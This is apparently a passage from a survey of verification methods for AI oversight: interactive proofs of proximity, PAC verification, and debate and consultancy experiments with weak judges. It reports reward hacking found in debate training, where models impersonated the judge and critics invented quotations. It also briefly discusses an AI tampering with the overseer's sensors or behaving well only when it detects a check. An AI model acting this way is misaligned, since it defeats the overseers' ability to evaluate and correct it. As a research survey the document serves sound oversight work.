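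Random checks are enough when each record is right or wrong by itself, but many claims are about the data as a whole, for example that the transfers in a bank's ledger never form a loop. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, combined random checks with questioning to test such claims. Their verifier reads only some of the input's n bits, at positions it chooses, and exchanges messages with a prover that has read them all. Completeness is the same as in other interactive proofs, but soundness is weaker, because the verifier is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the input is far from having the claimed property, meaning that more than, say, 1% of its bits would have to change. The verifier may accept an input that lacks the property if changing 1% of its bits or fewer would be enough, as with the single false label.

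The verifier can read less of the input if the prover sends more. At one extreme, the verifier reads all n bits and needs no prover. At the other, the prover sends a copy of the whole input, and the verifier compares it with the original at 300 random positions, then does the computation on the copy. If the copy has the property but the original is far from having it, the two must differ in more than 1% of positions, so the comparison will probably reveal that the copy is false.

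Rothblum and colleagues found protocols between these extremes for every property in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. The verifier reads about √n bits and exchanges about √n bits with the prover, in a number of rounds that grows slowly with n. With only two rounds, both figures rise to about n^(3/4). For a million bits of data, ignoring smaller factors, each figure is about 1,000 with many rounds and 32,000 with two. They also proved that for some properties in NC, the two figures must add up to at least about √n in any two-round protocol.

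This method can sometimes replace the second debater in checking computations that use human judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses an interactive proof of proximity to verify computations that would give the same result even if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong. The verifier then only needs to check that the prover reported most of the judgments correctly, which it can do by sampling.

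### Collecting records and evaluating them

An overseer often wants only an average, such as the share of a model's answers to medical questions that are complete. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) count the work of collecting a real question separately from the work of evaluating the model's answer to it, which may take an expert.

Suppose a developer claims a rate of 70%. An auditor collects 10,000 fresh questions, enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. The developer's experts rate all 10,000 answers, the developer reports every rating, and the auditor's experts then rate a random 300 of them. If the developer's average over the 10,000 answers is off by more than one point, more than 1% of its ratings must be false, and the 300 checks will probably find one. The auditor gets a figure that is right to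 within about two points by having its experts rate 300 answers instead of 10,000.

For a margin of error g, the prover reduces the verifier's evaluations from about 1/g² to about 1/g, but the verifier still has to collect about 1/g² fresh records. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction can lower the number of records unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. As in the two-worlds proof for debate, this is because a small sample looks much the same whether the true rate is 70% or 71%.

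The result changes if a public program generates the questions from random seeds. The developer and the auditor can agree to take the seeds from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. The developer then evaluates all 10,000 questions once, and any number of auditors can each regenerate and check 300 of them. Generated questions are the output of a computation, which the auditor can mostly leave to the developer, whereas questions from real users are facts that the auditor has to collect.

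Honest experts also disagree, which limits how precise a claim the auditor can check. The protocol for this case works only if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides would rate 3% of the answers differently, the margin has to be more than 6 percentage points.

Spot checks work for pure computation too. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) covers estimates of how much each training example affected a model. The prover does most of the evaluations and the verifier repeats a random subset, which cuts the verifier's computation from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε². For an error ε of 0.01, that is a drop from a million to 10,000, ignoring constants.

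### Whether a model is nearly the best of its kind

A company that sells a trained model may claim more than a certain error rate. It may claim that no other model of the same type would do much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define what it means to verify this. Let H be a class of models that give yes-or-no labels, and let L(h) be the share of cases in the population that model h gets wrong. In *PAC verification* (for "probably approximately correct"), the verifier ends by either rejecting or accepting a model h. An honest prover gets a model accepted with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever the prover does, the probability is at most δ that the verifier accepts a model that fails the condition

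L(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of L(h′) + ε

The verifier can estimate the left side, how often h is wrong, from a few hundred random examples, however complicated the class is. If it already knows that some model in the class is perfect, this estimate is all it needs. Learning such a model can take far more examples, because the number grows with the class's *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. In this situation, the number of examples saved by checking instead of learning grows with d, without limit.

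The verifier usually doesn't know how well the best model in the class does, so an error rate of 15% could be excellent or poor. The verifier needs evidence that no other model in the class does much better.

For some classes of models, the prover can supply evidence that no model in the class does much better. Consider models that predict a disease whenever a blood test is above some cutoff. The prover might point out that 10% of the population are ill and score below 40, while another 10% are healthy and score above 60. Every cutoff misclassifies all of at least one of these groups, so none can have an error rate below 10%. The verifier can check both percentages on a modest sample, and then knows that a cutoff with an 11% error rate is nearly the best possible.

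A model with a separate cutoff for each of d groups of patients needs d pairs of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier can check all d pairs together with about √d examples, while learning the class takes about d. With a million cutoffs, that is about 1,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy. Their guarantee is weaker than the definition above, because the accepted model may have up to twice the best error rate, plus ε. Learning a model to this weaker standard still takes about d examples.

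*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) achieves the full guarantee for a related class of models, which answer yes on up to d separate intervals of a line. The verifier needs about √d examples, but the honest prover needs about d², more than it would take to learn the model.

They also proved that for any class of VC dimension d, every protocol needs at least about √d examples. The argument uses d equally common cases that the class can label in every possible way. In one world, a new coin toss decides the label each time a case is drawn, so every model is wrong half the time. In another, each case has a fixed label, and some model in the class is perfect. Until the verifier draws the same case twice, its examples look alike in both worlds. A dishonest prover in the second world can therefore behave as an honest one would in the first and get the verifier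 to accept a model that is wrong about half the time. With a million cases, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% only after about 1,200 draws, as in the birthday problem. In a later version of the paper, Mutreja and Shafer raised the minimum to about √d/ε². Since learning takes about d/ε² examples, a prover can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at most about √d.

A prover's help sometimes saves the verifier almost no examples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of models over about d² possible cases, where every model answers no on exactly half of the cases. If the right answer is always yes, the verifier knows every label in advance, and the best model is the one whose errors fall on the rarest cases. The verifier doesn't know how common each case is, and whatever the prover sends, it needs about d examples to find that out well enough, which is about as many as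 it would need to learn the class.

### Ordinary data and unusual data

The verifier may also want to know something about the data, such as its entropy or how many different values it contains. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began the study of proofs of such claims in 2018. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum later showed that a prover can help with every property that stays the same when the values are renamed, including these two. Their verifier needs about √k samples when there are k possible values, and it has to keep its random choices secret. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes a protocol of Herman's that makes those choices public but needs about k^(2/3) samples. For a million possible values, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

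The prover's own access to the data also matters. According to Couteau and colleagues, Herman and Rothblum showed in 2025 that an honest prover with too few samples to learn the whole distribution can't usefully reduce the verifier's work in checking many natural properties, including whether all values are equally common.

In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) found that checking a claim can be much harder than checking its opposite. Suppose the prover claims that a million values are all equally common. That claim already describes the data completely, so the verifier could work out alone anything an honest prover would say. Any protocol could therefore be run without a prover, and testing the claim that way is known to take about √k samples, where k is the number of possible values. Much smaller samples contain too few repeated values to test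 the claim. A sample of 5,000 contains about 12 matching pairs if all million values are equally common, and about 25 if only half of them ever occur. A sample of 300 will probably contain none in either case.

The opposite claim, that the data is far from uniform, takes a fixed number of samples, however many values there are:

1. The verifier tosses a coin. Depending on the result, it sends the prover either a real sample or a value that it picked at random from the whole million.
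2. The prover guesses which of the two it received.
3. The verifier repeats this and counts the correct guesses.

If half the values never occur, a prover that knows which ones can correctly guess 75% of the time whether a value was sampled from the data or chosen uniformly at random, but if the data is uniform, no prover can do better than 50%. A hundred rounds, which use about 50 real samples, are enough to tell the two cases apart. The test has the same form as the one for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic.

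Canonne and colleagues imagine a data seller who wants to show that a data set is worth buying without giving it away. An overseer will more often want to verify a harder kind of claim, that the data matches a known pattern, such as "These logs look like those of a normal week." Verifying this takes many samples for the same reason that verifying uniformity does.

### Few examples and a lot of computing

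These theorems count examples and computing time separately, and a prover may reduce one without reducing the other. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) studies learning methods that query the data k times, where each query may depend on earlier answers. Gradient descent is one such method, since each step estimates how a small change to the model would affect the average error. A learner needs about √k/τ² examples to answer every query to within τ, because queries chosen in light of earlier answers can end up fitting the quirks of a single sample.

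In this scheme, the learner publishes the model with a list of all the answers. A user with the list can work out every question in advance, and then needs only about log k/τ² examples to check all k answers. For a million questions and a τ of 0.01, that is roughly 140,000 examples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants. The computing time doesn't fall, because the user still has to rerun the algorithm to work out the questions.

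Ngo and Kim also prove that this can't be fixed in general. In a broad family of protocols, the verifier uses data only to estimate averages, and it needs at least about 2^√d questions to verify a class of VC dimension d. When d is 10,000, that is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ questions, even though a modest sample would contain all the answers. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for intervals avoids the problem because it checks for repeated examples, which averages don't show.

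Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, find a similar imbalance when they relax the question. Testing whether 100 yes-or-no features of patients are completely random takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples. But a doctor may only want to know whether some simple rule picks out a group that is unusually common. For rules from a class of VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are enough. A polynomial number of samples is enough even if the class contains every circuit up to some polynomial size. But the obvious test has to try every rule in the class, and there are exponentially many circuits. An observer looking only for patterns it could feasibly detect can therefore collect enough data, but can't feasibly run this test on it.

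A prover can also close a computation gap by supplying better data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider rules that combine a limited number of odd-or-even checks on the input bits. Random examples contain enough information to identify the best such rule, but theorists believe no efficient method can find it from them. Someone who can choose cases and look up their labels can find the rule efficiently. The verifier can't look up labels itself, so it asks the prover to do so, and it arranges its questions so that it already knows some of the answers from its own random examples. The prover doesn't know which answers these are, so it risks getting caught whenever it lies.

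### Where the verifier's samples come from

Most of these guarantees hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but none holds if the prover chooses the verifier's samples. Cryptography alone doesn't remove this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company could prove it ran the promised training program correctly and still deliver a bad model, because the program may have run on skewed data. The client can protect itself with a small sample of its own. In Ngo and Kim's scheme, a user who accepts a certificate knows the model is valid for the user's own population, even if the developer trained it on a different one.

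Small flaws in the sample do limited damage to overall rates, but they matter far more for small groups and rare events. If the verifier's source and the real population differ by at most τ in the probability of any event, every rate over the whole population is off by at most τ. A mismatch of 2% hardly matters for an overall rate of 70%. But if the whole mismatch falls within a group that makes up 10% of the population, it can shift a rate for that group by 20 points. A 2% mismatch could also completely hide a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

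Couteau and colleagues describe a September 2026 paper by Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser in which the prover and the verifier see the input through separate noisy channels. Proofs of proximity still exist for every property in NC if the honest prover sees the input without noise and the noise rate is known. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some properties have no such proof without those conditions.

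An AI system that can tamper with its sensors, like the one guarding the diamond, breaks the assumption entirely. If it controls the instrument that the overseer uses for its 300 checks, the prover is in effect supplying all 300 results, and a larger sample won't help. A system that behaves well only when it detects a check causes the same problem without touching a sensor. Couteau and colleagues exclude a version of this by assuming that the model stays fixed throughout the audit.

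The overseer could try to test whether its source is honest, but that takes real samples to compare the source against. Canonne and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer. In most rounds, the verifier would have no real sample and would send a made-up challenge that looks just like a real one. A prover that gains from passing and can't tell the rounds apart would do best to answer honestly every time. A small share of the rounds would still need a real sample that the prover hasn't touched, and Canonne and colleagues leave the details to future work.

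## Debate experiments with hidden texts and with weaker judges

Most theorems about debate concern a judge that can't do enough computation, but the earliest experiment gave the judge too little information. Both setups come from the same 2018 paper. AI systems were then mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues couldn't easily find debaters that reasoned better than their judge. They instead gave the debaters an image that the judge couldn't see, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

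### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from a few random pixels. With six pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with four pixels 48.2%. In the debates, one debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel's value, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fit the revealed pixels better. The true digit won for 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

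These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge working alone chose among ten digits and the judge of the debate chose between two. In another version, the dishonest debater didn't commit to a digit and the judge again chose among all ten. The judge's accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still 15 and 11.5 points higher than with random pixels.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a forum post, describes a stricter version of the experiment. The judge sees four of the 36 squares in an image of a digit. A network of the same design recognizes 99.2% of the digits when it sees whole images, so the judge lacks pixels rather than the ability to interpret them. The post also adds a baseline that the 2018 paper lacked. In this baseline, *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer. Here the consultant names a digit and picks all four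 squares that the judge sees.

A judge that had learned only from random squares was easy to fool. As the consultant searched harder for persuasive squares, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. Accuracy under debate held steady, but it was never more than about 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 ways to pick four squares. When the judge instead learned from squares that the players had chosen, and could see their claims, consultancy reached 94.4% on the digits. No form of debate did better, so the second debater had mostly been protecting a judge without this training from manipulation.

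The post also explains why pixels may be a poor test of debate. A judge that has unlimited computing power but sees only four squares has no use for arguments, because it can work out anything the debaters could say about those squares. Arguments are useful to a judge with limited computing power because the debaters have already done some of the computation. If that is right, arguments should help most when the judge can see everything. Experiments of that kind came later.

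### Stories that the judge had no time to read, or couldn't read at all

The next experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which take 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story, enough to read about 375 words. Some workers also saw short quotations that writers had picked to support each of two answers, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

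The same group then added counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72% to 73% of the time when they also saw arguments. The difference wasn't significant.

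In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story in each turn, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well.

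It is hard to say which change produced the better result. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues credited the hidden story, the longer debates and the judge's chance to ask questions. But the debaters were also more experienced, and the baseline was different. The comparison with consultancy also has a weakness, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June.

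The judges in this experiment could see more of the text by extending the debate. Each extra round took 0.05 points off their score, which was otherwise log₂ p, where p was the probability they assigned to the right answer. Two debaters could together reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round, so revealing the whole story would have taken about 56 rounds and lost the judge about 2.75 points. The text was therefore obtainable, like the soil sample under the factory, but the penalty for seeing all of it was larger than the one point a judge would gain by going from a coin flip to certainty.

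In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story experiment with language models as debaters. According to Longterm Wiki, their human judges were 88% accurate, against a baseline of 60%.

### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, whereas nearly all the earlier evidence came from one set of stories. The team used 128 questions from each task, each with two possible answers, and made about five million model calls in total. The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four language models, three of them weaker than the debaters. A debate usually had three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. In consultancy, a single copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for one answer, and the team ran each question twice so that it defended each answer once.

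In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and software checked their quotations. In five others, everyone saw only the question. These five covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and advanced science. The ninth task combined questions with images that everyone could see.

Debate beat consultancy in general. The more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone, without the article:

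| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, same question for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the middle two rows are the most informative, because Gemma may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. On the image task, debate made no significant difference. Judges did better when they could read the article themselves than after any debate about it.

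With only 128 questions per task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit on a single task, because the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about 8 points. Combining the five text tasks reduces the margin to under 4 points, but debate may work quite differently from one task to another.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the team looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, judges tended to believe it whether or not it was right. In debate, judges noticed the stronger model's mistakes much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

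The study includes one pair of tasks built from the same source, GPQA, a collection of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In the plain version, everyone sees only the question and the two answers. In the other version, the debaters also have an expert's explanation of the right answer, which they can quote to the judge. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the explanation both gives the debaters something to show the judge and tells them which answer is right, which should make the honest debater more convincing. The statistical tests combine all tasks of the same type, so they don't establish how much the explanation changed debate's benefit on GPQA.

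It isn't clear that the explanation is missing information, either. A judge that already knows the relevant science could in principle derive much of the explanation from the question. By the definitions used for RSA-896, hiding the explanation would then create a computation gap, even though the study classes the task as having an information asymmetry.

### Memorized facts and unread pages

Kenton and colleagues describe the tasks without an article as having no information asymmetry. The debaters and the judge do see the same text, but a larger model has usually memorized more facts. If a general-knowledge question depends on the date of a treaty, a judge that never learned the date can't derive it from the question. It lacks a fact just as much as a judge that can't read the story. The description fits the logic task much better. A typical question lists statements such as "Fae is a cat"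 and asks whether a conclusion follows, so the question contains all the information the judge needs.

The judges' mistakes differ in the same way. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a reasoning error, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. Only one of the 12 mistakes about misconceptions was a logical error. In six, the question was ambiguous, and in one, it couldn't be settled without outside information.

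Classifying a hidden story as missing knowledge is also doubtful, because it can represent a text that the judge has but lacks the time to read, like the company records on the overseer's own disk. Parrish and colleagues chose long texts because the answer is in them but takes a long time to find.

The main practical difference between a judge who lacks time to read the story and a judge who lacks the story itself is whether they can check quotations. An overseer who has the text can use software to find a quoted sentence in seconds, but one without it has to trust whoever supplies the quotation or the tool that checks it. Kenton and colleagues worry that such a tool might not be available in real oversight. It would be easy to build for an overseer who has the text, so experiments with verified quotations represent an overseer who lacks time better than one who lacks the text.

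The quotations may also explain most of the gain. Kenton and colleagues point out that Khan's results suggest judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had already found that quotations helped and arguments didn't. If the quotations do explain most of the gain, the debaters were mainly useful for finding the right passage, and these experiments provide little evidence that debate helps a judge follow difficult reasoning.

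### Checking answers with everything visible

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested difficult reasoning directly, using 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The consultancy baseline had no critic.

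They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This matters because consultancy makes judges approve answers too readily. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.41.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. One of the three, a programming pairing, gained 14 points at first but only 7 when rerun with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

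Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critic to help:

- The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. It isn't enough that the strong model checks answers better than it produces them, because that was true in all five pairings.
- The judge has to check the critic's objections for itself. In one failed pairing, the judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun to summarize what the critic said.

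On programming problems, a useful objection is often an input that makes the program fail. The judge could have found this input alone with enough time, but once the critic names it, the judge only has to work through that one case, just as someone given the factors of RSA-896 only has to multiply them.

The conditions are only a hypothesis, since they rest on five pairings. The three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the difference. To check whether extra computation explains debate's advantage, Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant on the programming problems, which didn't close the gap. But the second consultant gave the judge another argument to read without giving it more time to think.

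Weak judges can do badly even when nothing is hidden. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested them on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, focusing on questions where two stronger models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about chance. When the models could instead look for the point they disagreed about and change their answers, the figure rose to 62.1%.

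Jiang and colleagues conclude that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. Their method does better partly because the judge's task is easier: often the judge only has to confirm an answer the models have agreed on. The method also assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, so it doesn't replace debate for an overseer who suspects they aren't.

### Claims without sources

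People may be better than weak models at judging debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people about 10 scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

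The 507 judgments are split across five conditions, and the main result comes from one of them. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The margin of error on the final accuracy of 57.6% is about 10 points either way, so it may be no better than a coin flip. The group's initial accuracy was also 10 points lower than the consultancy group's, which left more room to improve by chance. The study had no control group that reconsidered on its own and answered again.

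The gain is more believable because accuracy also rose in another condition, where judges later discussed the debate in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began, though this change wasn't significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. The discussion didn't raise accuracy further. Taking a vote among separate judges worked better, raising group accuracy from 43% to 62.5%.

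The result is surprising because many of the statements are about plain facts. One, for example, concerns whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Nobody can work that out by thinking, and the debaters had no verified quotations. The two-worlds argument rules out learning from unverified claims only when both answers fit everything the judge knows. Many people know something about Concorde, which could make the false story harder to believe. The debaters may also have been poor liars, since their developers had trained them to be truthful.

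Model judges had mixed results over more than 75,000 decisions. When the team didn't prompt them with a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges had learned many of the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain than the people did. For Gemma, debate seems to have overturned correct beliefs more often than it corrected false ones.

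### Debate as a training method

All of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, although Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes training a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and supplied the reward. In ordinary training of this kind, the model eventually learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution.

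Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Many solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

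Some of the stability may have other causes. The team used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so it may also have learned more slowly to exploit the judge. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, which can require solving the problem again even after someone has found a flaw in the reasoning.

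In one part of the study, the team directly reduced how much the judge could think by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to exploit. Letting the first model reply to the critic now helped, though it hadn't with the normal judge. Training with the weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The judge saw the same problems throughout, so the debaters' work partly made up for the missing computation. However, the critic often invented quotations, and both sides resorted to capital letters.

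### Give the judge the text, or give it time

None of these studies compares the two remedies on the same questions. The missing control would take one judge and give it either the missing text or more time to think, with no debate. That leads to four conditions:

| | Short thinking time | Long thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | Starting accuracy | Gain from computation alone |
| With the text | Gain from information alone | Accuracy with both |

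Suppose a judge starts at 55% accuracy. If the hidden text raises its accuracy to 90% and extra time leaves it at 55%, the questions mostly involve an information gap. If the results are reversed, they mostly involve a computation gap. On some questions, neither may help without the other, as when an auditor needs a company's ledger and a week to go through it.

Researchers would then run the same debates with the judge in its starting condition, to see whether debate improves accuracy on questions that can be answered by reading the text, on those that can be answered by thinking, or on both kinds. They should also run debates without verified quotations, because otherwise a gain might come only from the text that the debaters reveal.

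Earlier studies have tried parts of this design. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared judges with and without an article, and separately tested asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The reasoning either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. But these judges were older models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In pilot tests for their first study, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference. Their judges could use the extra time to read or to think, and a proper control would have to separate the two.

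The expert explanations in GPQA contain both facts and reasoning, so a judge who receives one gets the result of someone else's computation. A cleaner experiment would provide only the facts, such as a reaction rate or a physical constant, and leave the derivation to the judge. Reading the text also uses computation, so judges without it should get as much computation for thinking as the others have left after reading.

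The samples would have to be larger than in most of these studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 questions in each condition if the conditions use separate questions. They would usually need fewer if all four conditions used the same questions. Running the same questions in every condition costs little with model judges, and a fresh copy of the judge can answer each time without remembering the earlier attempt. Each human judge could see a question only once, because people remember their earlier answers.

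More thinking time can also help a model recall a fact from its training, which would then look like a fact the model had derived. Researchers could reduce this problem by using stories and records written after the judge's training ended.
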